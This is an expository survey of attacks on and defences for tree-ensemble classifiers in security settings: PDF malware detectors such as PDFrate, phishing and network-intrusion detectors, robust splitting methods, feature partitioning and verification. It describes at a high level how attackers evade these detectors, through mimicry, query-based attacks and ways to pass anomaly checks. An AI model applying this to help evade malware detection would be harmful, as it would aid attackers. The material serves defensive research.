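The extra "uncertain" answer stops most of these files, but a third still pass when the attacker knows everything. Someone also has to examine the uncertain files another way, such as by opening them in a sandbox. The version of PDFrate trained on public files classed 1.6 per cent of the 100,000 ordinary documents as uncertain.

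A second version, trained on more than 100,000 documents that its operators had not made public, was uncertain about far fewer files. Smutz and Stavrou used it to measure how the width of the uncertain range affects both drawbacks. The attacker who crafted the files for this test knew the features and the algorithm but had the wrong training data.

| Share of votes that counts as uncertain | Benign documents marked uncertain | Crafted files that pass as benign |
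|---|---|---|
| No uncertain range | 0% | 84% |
| 40–60% | 0.15% | 31% |
| 35–65% | 0.26% | 12% |
| 25–75% | 0.46% | 7% |
| 10–90% | 1.27% | 0% |

Keeping the training set secret gives little protection when a simple majority decides, and 84 per cent of the files still pass. It protects much better when combined with the uncertain range.

Examining uncertain files can also improve the detector. Smutz and Stavrou took 10,000 new documents and added to the training set only the 200 that the forest had classified as uncertain or malicious, with their correct labels. The number of benign documents marked uncertain in the large test fell from 1,611 to 209. Adding all 10,000 reduced it to 182 but required labelling fifty times as many documents.

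The method fails when the trees agree on the wrong answer. Maiorca and colleagues had built files in the opposite way, by hiding malicious content in benign documents. Even with the uncertain range, the version trained on public data classified 200 of 300 such files as benign. The other version let 81 pass, all of one type, in which the malicious part sat in a place that PDFrate doesn't examine. These files had the features of a benign document, so the trees agreed. When Smutz and Stavrou took out the hidden part and submitted it separately, the two versions gave it scores of 97.6 and 100 per cent. A detector that unpacks documents before measuring them would have helped with these files, but more trees would not.

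These results also do not include a test of an attacker who plans for the uncertain range. Xu and colleagues' program stopped as soon as a score dropped below one half. It could have continued until three quarters of the trees voted "benign", but the results do not show how much longer that would have taken. Smutz and Stavrou advise operators to hide exact scores, which would prevent such a search from using them as a guide, though some attacks need only the verdict.

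### Random data or random features

Smutz and Stavrou also tested whether resampled training data or random subsets of features make disagreement a useful warning. They used ensembles of 100 support vector machines, in which they could vary each kind of randomness separately. They attacked these ensembles with files that reliably fool a single support vector machine.

When the machines differed only in their training examples, the ensemble classified all of the crafted files as benign, at every sample size from 12.5 to 100 per cent of the training set. When each machine saw all the examples but only a tenth of the features, the ensemble marked 99 of 100 crafted files as uncertain or malicious in one test and 92 in the other. It still classified 93 of 100 ordinary benign files correctly. With only a twentieth of the features per machine, it classified just two of the benign files correctly,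 so the number of features needs to be chosen carefully.

This fits the earlier account of how a forest's design affects its response to noise and attacks. Support vector machines trained on different samples of the same data still rely on the same features, so changing those features fools them together. The experiment didn't include trees, which are more sensitive to changes in the sample, so resampling may contribute somewhat more in a forest.

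Disagreement among the trees can also reveal new malware. Smutz and Stavrou trained a forest to recognise malicious Android apps, leaving one family of malware out of the training data at a time. On average, the forest marked 75.2 per cent of the missing family as uncertain and 8.2 per cent as malicious, while an existing linear detector caught 50.6 per cent. The comparison favours the forest because it could mark apps as uncertain. In an ordinary test, it also marked 4.5 per cent of benign apps as uncertain.

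### Three attacks on phishing and network data

In a July 2026 preprint, Rajhans and Khawarev test random forests and boosted trees on four security data sets. One describes the addresses and structure of phishing pages. The other three describe network traffic: UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT (traffic from connected devices) and HIKARI-2021 (which covers encrypted connections). Their forests have 100 or 200 trees.

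Rajhans and Khawarev let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations (an L-infinity limit on the rescaled features). They average accuracy over ten sizes of change from 0 to 0.3, so a model that resists small changes but fails completely at larger ones can still get a middling score.

The three attacks used were ZOO, which estimates a gradient from the model's scores; HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions; and Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to an error.

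| Data set | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 97.7% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| | Boosted trees | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 96.4% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Boosted trees | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 99.8% | 67.9% | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| | Boosted trees | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
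| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 99.8% | 65.4% | 61.9% | 49.2% |
| | Boosted trees | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

On UNSW-NB15, a tester who used only ZOO and HopSkipJump would have thought the forest fairly robust. Under Square Attack, its accuracy was close to zero once the changes exceeded 0.167 standard deviations. Square Attack needed only 150 queries per input, while ZOO made almost 900 for each size of change. (The preprint gives ZOO's result on this forest as 80.6 per cent in its main table but 94.9 per cent in a later passage. Square Attack does far more damage by either figure.)

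The forest was more robust than boosted trees on phishing data and less robust on UNSW-NB15. On the other two data sets, the models were within about five points of each other under Square Attack. So these results don't show that either kind of model is more robust in general.

### A failed attack as a noise test

On the phishing data, ZOO lowered the accuracy of the boosted trees only from 98.1 to 98.0 per cent, and a tenfold increase in the number of steps made no difference. Attacks of this kind find almost no gradient on trees, and Rajhans and Khawarev liken ZOO's changes to random noise. If the comparison with noise is right, random changes leave the model 98.0 per cent accurate, while deliberately chosen changes within the same limit reduce its accuracy to 36.2 per cent.

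That would be a very clear example of noise tolerance without resistance to attack, but the preprint contains no separate test with random noise. ZOO moves each feature up or down according to the sign of its estimated gradient. Where the estimate is exactly zero, the attack may leave the feature unchanged, depending on the program, so it may have disturbed the inputs less than random noise of the permitted size would have. For the forests, ZOO's results cannot substitute for a noise test, because the attack partly worked on them.

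The figures in the table also come from single runs. ZOO and Square Attack used 300 test examples per model, and HopSkipJump used 120. At an accuracy near 50 per cent, chance gives a typical error of about 3 percentage points with 300 examples and 4.6 with 120. The difference between 80.6 and 84.4 per cent for the forest on UNSW-NB15 could easily be chance, but the drop to 18.4 per cent could not. Rajhans and Khawarev also ran the experiments with five random seeds, but they report those results only for the stability of the models' explanations under attack and for the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on boosted trees, which averaged between 53 and 58 points on each data set and varied little. They give no such figures for the forest's accuracy.

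Security analysts often see a list of the features that contributed most to an alert. The ZOO attack changed these lists for boosted trees even when the verdict stayed the same. An analyst could then investigate the wrong features even though the detector's verdict was correct.

### Retraining on crafted inputs

Rajhans and Khawarev also added crafted inputs to the training data, one for every four original examples, and retrained the models. They made these inputs with Square Attack at the full limit of 0.3 standard deviations, then attacked the retrained models in the same way.

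| Data set | Model | Square Attack, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 76.9% | 72.0% |
| | Boosted trees | 37.2% | 75.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 18.4% | 34.0% |

Accuracy without an attack fell by less than one point in each case. Retraining roughly doubled the accuracy of the boosted trees under attack on phishing data, but the forest on UNSW-NB15 was still only 7 per cent accurate at the largest permitted change.

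The phishing forest's score fell by 4.9 points after retraining. Rajhans and Khawarev think the crafted inputs were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and suggest testing several perturbation sizes to choose a smaller one. Part of the loss may be due to chance, because the forest's score before retraining was 76.9 per cent here and 79.3 per cent in the main comparison, a difference of 2.4 points with no change in training.

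The PDFrate experiments also suggest that the defender has to guess which attack to train against. When Šrndić and Laskov retrained a forest on examples of one attack, it resisted that attack well, but its accuracy against their own mimicry attack stayed below 10 per cent. Training on mimicry restored resistance to mimicry, but a real attacker can try a different attack.

### Changes that real files and traffic allow

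The main objection to many of these experiments is that the crafted inputs could not exist. Rajhans and Khawarev change every feature independently, although the number of packets in a connection limits how many bytes it can carry. They also encode the network protocol as a number, and the changed number may not correspond to any protocol. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who argue that much research on network security has borrowed unrealistic assumptions from work on images. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) makes a similar point about PDF files, noting that attacks on a table of features do not produce actual malware.

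An attack that works on a table of features may fail on real files, as an early test of PDFrate shows. Smutz and Stavrou replaced the six most important features of malicious files with random values typical of benign ones, which badly reduced detection. The attacker chose the features and drew the values from the benign class, so this wasn't random noise in the usual sense. Šrndić and Laskov repeated the attack with ten features, first in the table of features and then in real files. It worked in the table but was almost useless in the files, where they could change only five of the ten features and each change shifted others as well.

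Redundant features can therefore protect a detector. An attacker can easily change several related measurements with one action, such as the average and peak vibration of a bearing, but he will find it hard to give each one the value he wants.

The objection doesn't apply to the successful attacks on PDFrate. Šrndić and Laskov controlled only a third of the features and still produced working files that most trees classified as benign. Xu and colleagues checked every file's behaviour in a sandbox and evaded the detector with all 500 malicious files they tried. Fewer changes are possible when the file must keep working, but in PDFrate those changes still affected enough of the features that decided the vote.

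Researchers can also make the restrictions on attackers too tight. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier studies often let attackers only add content, assuming that removing anything would break the malware. Their own program also removed and replaced parts of files, and many of the resulting versions still worked.

A limit on the size of each change can allow changes that are impossible in practice and forbid ones that an attacker could make. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so Rajhans and Khawarev's limit allows a change of at most 0.15. No real page can have the value 0.15, and the limit forbids the change from 0 to 1 that a phisher could make. Many of the phishing features are yes-or-no features. The phisher builds the whole page and controls most of what the detector measures, so the forest's 79.3 per cent under Square Attack may be too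 optimistic. For network traffic, impossible combinations of feature values may make a forest look weaker than it is, while the limit of 150 queries may make it look stronger.

Knowing which changes an attacker can make also helps the defender, who can concentrate on those instead of every conceivable change. For example, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* finds that, with one set of Hidost's features, inserting anything into the part of a document that holds its pages can switch on at most 1,195 features.

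The best recent evidence that such restrictions can protect a forest is Zaro's 2026 test on network traffic, described earlier. The forest still detected nearly all the attacks, although the attacker could change about half of the features. That is a larger share than Šrndić and Laskov controlled in PDFrate, so the number of features an attacker can change is a poor measure of the danger. Zaro also limited the size of the changes, while a malware author can add as much to a PDF file as it will hold.

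## Building and certifying forests against the worst case

Ordinary training scores a split on the training examples as they are. Robust training picks the split that best separates the classes after an imaginary attacker has moved those examples by up to a set limit.

### Scoring a split after an attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, let every feature of every training example move by up to ε, which is an L-infinity limit. A split tests only one feature, so the attacker can affect it only through examples whose value lies within ε of the threshold. Each of these can end up on either side, and all the others stay where they are. The robust gain of a split is the lowest gain that any such assignment produces:

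robust gain = minimum of the gain over all assignments of the examples within ε.

The algorithm takes the feature and threshold with the highest robust gain. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

Suppose a node holds ten bearings with these readings:

| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.30, 0.35, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.62, 0.65, 0.68, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Temperature | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.88 | 0.22, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |

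A split at vibration 0.60 separates the classes perfectly and has a Gini gain of 0.50. A split at temperature 0.50 puts one bearing of each class on the wrong side and has a gain of 0.18. Ordinary training therefore chooses vibration.

With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move three sound and three faulty bearings across the vibration threshold. If the attacker moves all three sound bearings up and two of the faulty ones down, the left side holds two of each class and the right side three of each, so the gain is zero. No other vibration threshold has a robust gain above 0.125. No temperature lies within 0.1 of 0.50, so the temperature split at 0.50 keeps its gain of 0.18 and robust training chooses it. If the tree stopped there, it would get 20 per cent of these bearings wrong with or without an attack. A tree with the vibration split would get none wrong without an attack and 60 per cent wrong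 under one.

### Finding the worst assignment quickly

Six examples that can each go to either side of a split allow 64 assignments, and thirty allow more than a billion. For two classes and Gini impurity, only the number of examples from each class on each side matters, which makes the search much smaller. Chen and colleagues prove that the gain falls as the share of sound bearings that go left approaches the share of faulty bearings that go left. Their algorithm tries each possible number of examples from one class going left and calculates which number from the other class brings the two shares closest together.

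For boosted trees, they use a quicker approximation that tries only four assignments: no example moves, all those within reach go left, all go right, or all switch sides. For the vibration split, the gains are 0.50, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.02, so the approximation gives a worst case of 0.02 when the true value is zero. The difference is harmless here, but in other splits the true worst case can be much worse than any of the four.

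GROOT, a method by Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer, calculates the worst case directly. According to *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting* (Buijs, 2020), Vos rewrote the splitting score to include the attacker and solved it analytically. In the example, the attacker can put between two and five of the five sound bearings on the left, and between zero and three of the five faulty ones. If these ranges allow equal shares of the two classes on the left, the worst gain is zero, apart from rounding to whole bearings. If they don't, the attacker brings the shares as close as possible by sending every movable example of the class over-represented on the left to the right, and every movable example of the other class to the left. A program can therefore calculate the worst case from four counts, however many examples are within reach.

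Vos also considered attackers who change only malicious examples. If only the owners of faulty bearings cheat, the attacker can send three faulty bearings left but can't move any sound ones, so the vibration split's worst-case gain is 0.125 instead of zero. A defender who can rule out some attacks therefore rejects fewer good splits.

Buijs tried to make trees more robust without simulating any attack. He designed splitting scores partly to keep malicious training examples far from the regions that the tree classifies as benign. In random forests, his best approach was on average 2.87 per cent more robust and 2.37 per cent more accurate than the best existing method he compared it with. In single trees, it was more accurate but 5.5 per cent less robust.

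### What robust splitting achieves

For each of up to 100 test examples per data set, Chen and colleagues used the exact solver to find the smallest L-infinity change that makes an ordinary or robust forest misclassify it.

| Data set | Accuracy: ordinary, robust | Average smallest change: ordinary, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.3%, 99.3% | 0.244, 0.396 |
| Diabetes | 76.0%, 75.3% | 0.072, 0.154 |
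| Digits 2 and 6 | 98.3%, 98.6% | 0.121, 0.341 |

The required change grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8, with almost no loss of accuracy. The robust trees could have more levels on two of the three data sets, eight instead of six for breast cancer and six instead of four for the digits. Without the extra depth, they might have been less accurate. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the gain in robustness, because changing the depth of ordinary boosted trees in another test never made them nearly as robust.

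The digits are also an easy case, because a threshold near the middle of the brightness scale makes changes of 0.3 almost harmless. When the useful differences between classes are smaller than ε, robust training cannot use them. On a data set of RNA sequences, Chen and colleagues' robust boosted trees were 88.0 per cent accurate, compared with 96.5 per cent for ordinary ones, and the average smallest change needed to alter a prediction rose only from 0.034 to 0.054.

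Robust splitting sometimes improved accuracy on unchanged data. The clearest gain was for a single tree trained on radar signals from the ionosphere, whose accuracy rose from 92.9 to 98.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the method prefers thresholds with few examples nearby, and random errors in the training data are less likely to affect such thresholds. Training against attacks may therefore also improve noise tolerance, but they did not test this separately.

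### Attackers with rules and a budget

An L-infinity limit treats all features alike, but a loan applicant can't change his age and is unlikely to want to report a lower income. *TREANT*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, therefore describes the attacker by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule specifies a feature, the values it applies to, how far the attacker can move the feature in each direction, and how much of the budget this uses. In their test on census records, a person can add up to 2,000 dollars to his reported capital gains for 50 units of the budget, or up to four hours to his working week for 100. With a budget of 120, he can use the first rule twice or the second once.

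TREANT must track these costs as the tree grows. If the attacker spends 50 units to send an example to the right at the root, only 70 are left to affect later splits on that path. The attacker can also change the attack once the tree has more leaves, and the paper illustrates how this can spoil robust splitting.

A regression tree has seven training examples, with target values of −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and its loss is the sum of squared errors. An ordinary split sends the first three examples left, where the tree predicts −1, and the other four right, where it predicts 2. The attacker can push only the third example, whose target is 0, across the split's threshold.

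| Tree | Loss under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary split, with leaves −1 and 2 | 5 |
| Robust split, with leaves −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Further split on the right, with new leaves 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| The same further split with a constraint, with new leaves 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

With the robust split, the attacker does best by pushing the third example right, where its squared error is 2.56, compared with 2.25 on the left. The algorithm then splits the right side again on a feature that the attacker cannot change. It puts the third example in a leaf with one of the 2s and predicts their average, 1. The attacker now does better by leaving the third example on the left, where its error is still 2.25. The new leaf then contains only the 2 but still predicts 1, so the total loss is higher than before the split.

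TREANT prevents this with a constraint. When it assumes that the attacker will send an example right, every later prediction for that example on the right must have at least as large an error as on the left. The new leaf must then predict at least 1.5, so the attacker gains nothing by sending the example left instead, and the split lowers the loss to 3. TREANT passes such constraints down to every later split that the example can reach.

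The next table compares random forests of TREANT trees with two earlier methods at the largest budget, using the area under the ROC curve. This area is 1 if the model ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

| Data set | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues' robust trees | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
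| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Calzavara and colleagues blame the poor results of the robust trees on the approximation with four assignments and on the lack of constraints further down the tree. The methods' scores were much closer against weaker attackers. On the census data, adversarial boosting scored 0.902 and TREANT 0.897 at the smallest budget.

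### Would random noise in training do?

Adding random errors to copies of the training data is much simpler than working out the worst case. It also discourages splits with narrow gaps, as the earlier example with a gap of 0.02 showed, but it may not do so enough. Suppose we make thousands of copies of each of the ten bearings and add a random error between −0.1 and +0.1 to every reading. About 15 per cent of the copies then land on the wrong side of the vibration threshold, and the gain of that split falls from 0.50 to 0.245. This is still higher than temperature's 0.18, so the tree splits on vibration, and an attacker who can change readings by up to 0.1 can make it misclassify six of the ten bearings. With errors twice as large, vibration's gain would fall to about 0.15 and the tree would split on temperature instead.

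Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, tested noisy training data alongside the robust methods. For each data set, they chose an L-infinity limit at which an attacker could overturn about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct answers. They tuned every method for accuracy both with and without an attack. The first figure in each cell below is the median accuracy without an attack, and the second is the accuracy under attack.

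| Data set | Ordinary forest | Noisy training data | Robust splitting (Chen) | GROOT | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 92%, 83% | 92%, 88% | 94%, 88% | 94%, 92% | 91%, 88% |
| Wine | 97%, 86% | 98%, 84% | 95%, 88% | 97%, 86% | 91%, 77% |
| German credit | 73%, 70% | 78%, 50% | 74%, 71% | 70%, 69% | 69%, 66% |
| Card fraud | 77%, 10% | – | 76%, 73% | 77%, 76% | – |
| Malware risk | 58%, 41% | – | 60%, 57% | 59%, 58% | – |
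| Adult income | 85%, 84% | – | 85%, 85% | 85%, 84% | – |

Training on noisy data helped on the ionosphere signals and made little difference on wine. On German credit, it made the forest more accurate on ordinary records but reduced its accuracy under attack from 70 to 50 per cent. Gerlach and colleagues say the effect depends on the data set. The smoothed stumps described earlier were also trained on noisy data, but their guarantee came from adding noise again at prediction time.

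The two fast robust methods made the greatest difference on card fraud, where changes of up to 0.00015 left the ordinary forest only 10 per cent accurate, although that limit was meant to overturn only about one correct answer in ten. They had nothing to improve on adult income, because the ordinary forest already resisted changes of the permitted size. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can appear robust because it mostly predicts the larger class, which was also a problem in the label-noise tests on German credit.

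TREANT did no better than Chen and colleagues' robust splitting on any of the three data sets where it finished, even though their forests used the four-assignment approximation. The attacker in this comparison could move every feature equally far in both directions, which is the case robust splitting was designed for. TREANT's rules are more useful when the attacker has different powers over different features.

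A single training run took between 0.04 and 0.6 seconds for an ordinary forest and between 0.4 and 3.2 seconds for a GROOT forest. For TREANT, it took between 9 and 48 minutes on the three small data sets. Tuning requires many such runs, and on the larger data sets TREANT exceeded the 48 hours that Gerlach and colleagues allowed for training, tuning and verification together.

### Dividing the features among the trees

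Robust splitting makes each tree harder to fool, but many trees can still depend on the same feature. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, limit this dependence directly. They assume an attacker who can change up to b features by any amount (an L0 limit). They randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 separate sets and train one tree on each. They repeat this for r rounds with a new division each time, so the forest has r(2b + 1) trees.

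Suppose an attacker changes k features. In each round, a feature belongs to only one set, so the attack reaches at most k trees per round and rk trees in all. If k is no greater than b, more than half of the trees give the same answer as before. That does not yet guarantee a correct vote, because some of those trees may have been wrong from the start. In the worst case, all rk trees switch from right to wrong, and the vote margin m drops by

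2rk / (r(2b + 1)) = 2k/(2b + 1).

The forest's answer is therefore safe if m is greater than 2k/(2b + 1). For two changed features, the margin must exceed 0.8 with five sets of features and 0.36 with eleven. With three sets, it would have to exceed 1.33, which is impossible.

The results on spam follow this pattern. All the forests have about 100 trees.

| Forest | No attack | One feature changed | Two features changed |
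|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| 3 sets (b = 1) | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| 5 sets (b = 2) | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| 11 sets (b = 5) | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Random 20% of features per tree | 90% | 82% | 70% |

The last row shows the random subspace method, which Ho published in 1998. It gives each tree a random selection of features, and these selections can overlap, yet it does almost as well as splitting the features into five separate sets. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving each tree few features. Limiting the trees in the partitioned and random-subspace forests to eight leaves may also have helped, since the ordinary forest's trees had no such limit.

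With more sets, each tree has fewer features to learn from, so accuracy without an attack falls from 93 to 86 per cent. The method works only if there are many informative features and the attacker cannot change several of them with one action. Damping a bearing, for example, changes both average and peak vibration, which count as two features in the formula if they are in different sets.

A forest built to resist a weaker attacker than it faces can do worse than an ordinary one. On breast-cancer records, the forest with three sets and the ordinary forest were both 91 per cent accurate when the attacker changed one feature. When the attacker changed two, the forest with three sets was 67 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary forest. By changing two features, an attacker can affect two thirds of the trees in the forest with three sets, which is enough to decide the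 vote.

### A defence against the wrong change

The guarantee for divided features also does not cover small changes to every feature at once. The first section's forest of nine trees, each with its own sensor, is a feature-partitioned forest with b = 4. It withstands changes of any size to four sensors, but an attacker can fool it by raising five readings by 0.081 each.

Adversarial boosting has a similar weakness. In each round of training, Kantchelian and colleagues used their fast L0 attack to craft inputs that fooled the trees built so far, then added those inputs to the training data. According to Chen and colleagues, the model was harder to fool with L0 attacks than an ordinary boosted model, but noticeably easier with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

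A likely reason is that training on crafted inputs made the model rely on many pixels instead of a few. An attacker who can change only a few pixels has little effect, but one who can change every pixel slightly can shift many small contributions in the same direction. Chen and colleagues give another reason, which is that the trees from the first rounds were never trained on crafted inputs and stay in the model unchanged. Robust splitting protects every tree, including those built first.

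On the same task, robust splitting with an L-infinity limit also helped against changes measured in L1 and L2. The average smallest L2 change that fooled the boosted trees rose from 0.182 to 0.781. The paper does not report results for L0, and a limit on how much each pixel can change gives no direct protection against an attacker who can turn a few pixels fully black or white.

A defender therefore has to decide what an attacker can change before choosing a training method, and then also test the model against other kinds of change. Retraining on crafted inputs, which gave uneven results in the 2026 tests on phishing and network data, has the same limitation.

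### Which leaves an input can reach

A certificate must cover every change within the limit, so a failed attack is not enough to prove that a prediction is safe. Certifying a prediction is easy for a single tree. Take the small bearing tree from the first section and a sound bearing with a vibration of 0.55 and a temperature of 0.50. With ε = 0.04, the vibration stays between 0.51 and 0.59 and the temperature between 0.46 and 0.54. Every possible vibration is below the root's threshold of 0.6, so the bearing must go left. Every possible temperature is below the next node's threshold of 0.7, so the bearing must reach the leaf "sound", and the prediction is certified. With ε = 0.1, the vibration can reach 0.65, so we have to follow both branches at the root. One of the leaves we then reach is "faulty", so an attack exists.

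The check visits each node at most once and narrows a feature's possible range each time a node on the path tests that feature. Checking even a tree with thousands of leaves therefore takes very little time.

We can find the reachable leaves of each tree in a forest in the same way, but a single changed input has to reach all the harmful leaves at once. Suppose a sound bearing has a vibration of 0.55 and the forest has three trees. The first votes "faulty" if the vibration is above 0.60, the second votes "faulty" if it is 0.50 or lower, and the third always votes "sound". With ε = 0.1, an attacker can make either of the first two trees vote "faulty", but not both, because the vibration can't be both above 0.60 and at or below 0.50. The forest's answer is safe, although adding up the worst result for each tree would give two wrong votes out of three.

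An exact verifier has to rule out such impossible combinations. With 100 trees and three reachable leaves in each, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations to consider. The exact solver described earlier avoids checking them one by one, but the problem remains NP-complete.

Approximate verifiers save time by assuming that some impossible combinations of votes can happen. They never certify an unsafe prediction, but they may fail to certify a safe one. The simplest version adds up each tree's worst vote. A tighter version splits the trees into small groups, finds the worst combination of votes that each group can actually produce, and adds up the results. In the example, grouping the first two trees is enough to prove that the forest is safe.

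Calzavara and colleagues use a quick check for attackers who can change a few features by any amount. A change can alter a tree's answer only if it reverses a test on the original input's path through the tree. For each feature, the check counts the correctly voting trees that test it on that path, treating upward and downward changes separately. It then adds up the largest counts, one for each feature the attacker may change, and assumes that all those trees switch to the wrong answer. On the breast-cancer data with two changed features, it certified 89.2 per cent accuracy for the forest with eleven sets of features, close to the true value of 90.0 per cent found by exhaustive search. For the forest with three sets, it certified nothing, although the true accuracy was 67.0 per cent. The check therefore works best on forests designed to limit the influence of each feature.

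### What an exact proof costs

Gerlach and colleagues timed exact verification with an open-source solver. Fixing ε in advance makes the task easier because the solver only has to check whether a successful attack exists within that limit, not find the smallest one. Verification still took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds per model, depending mainly on the data set. GROOT forests and forests with Chen and colleagues' splitting took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Most kinds of forest also took about ten times longer to verify than ordinary boosted trees.

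Verification time adds up because a developer who tunes a forest for robustness has to verify every version. Gerlach and colleagues therefore checked only a small sample of the data during tuning. They also tried a faster heuristic, but its results were inconsistent.

The time needed to check a forest rises roughly exponentially with both the depth and the number of its trees. Gerlach and colleagues varied both to find out whether smaller forests could stand in for larger ones, and measured the change needed to overturn a tenth of the correct answers. On the larger or more complex data sets, deeper trees were easier to attack. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more made little or no difference to the change needed. More trees can make a forest much more tolerant of random errors, but here they mostly made it slower to check. A forest with a tenth of the trees gave a similar estimate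 of the change needed, 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

Certificates for a set of test inputs do not cover inputs elsewhere. The program that Chandra and colleagues used in 2025 to find glitches looks for sharp changes in the output anywhere in the range of possible inputs. A defender can use both methods, since a model may resist small changes to every test input and still give wrong answers in narrow bands between those inputs.

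### Random trees and unusual leaves

Other defences leave the trees as they are and change how the forest uses them. One answers each query with a random selection of trees, so the attacker doesn't know which ones will vote. Suppose an attacker makes the smallest change that flips the votes of 51 of 101 trees. If 11 trees chosen at random decide the answer, the attack works only about half the time.

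An attacker who expects this can aim for a larger majority of wrong trees. With 70 of the 101 trees wrong, 11 random trees give the wrong answer 93 per cent of the time. If the service allows repeated attempts, even the smallest change is enough, because five tries with a 50 per cent chance each succeed at least once in 97 per cent of cases. The defence also makes predictions worse when there is no attack. The malicious file in the earlier example, which 65 of 101 trees classify correctly, would pass as benign in about 15 per cent of queries.

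We can also check whether an input reaches an unusual combination of leaves by comparing its leaves with those reached by training examples of the predicted class. If it shares only 20 of 100 leaves with its closest match, the trees are voting on a combination of values that did not occur together in the training data, and the forest can withhold its prediction. This check can catch crafted inputs because they often fall in the empty boxes described earlier. It needs no retraining, but it will also flag some genuine inputs that are rare.

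Gerlach and colleagues cite studies in which various detectors found up to 98 per cent of crafted inputs in tabular data, with few false alarms. Such figures can be misleading if the attacker did not know about the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed they could bypass ten published detectors for neural networks.

In a forest, the attacker can add the detector's rule to the search, because the exact method already has a variable for every leaf. To pass a detector that requires 60 matching leaves, the attacker picks a training example of the desired class and requires the changed input to reach at least 60 of that example's 100 leaves. If no attack satisfies this, he can try another example. The mimicry attack on PDFrate worked in much the same way, by moving malicious files towards real benign documents. The detector may force the attacker to make a larger change, which is useful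 when large changes are hard to make or easy to notice, but a malware author can often make them easily.
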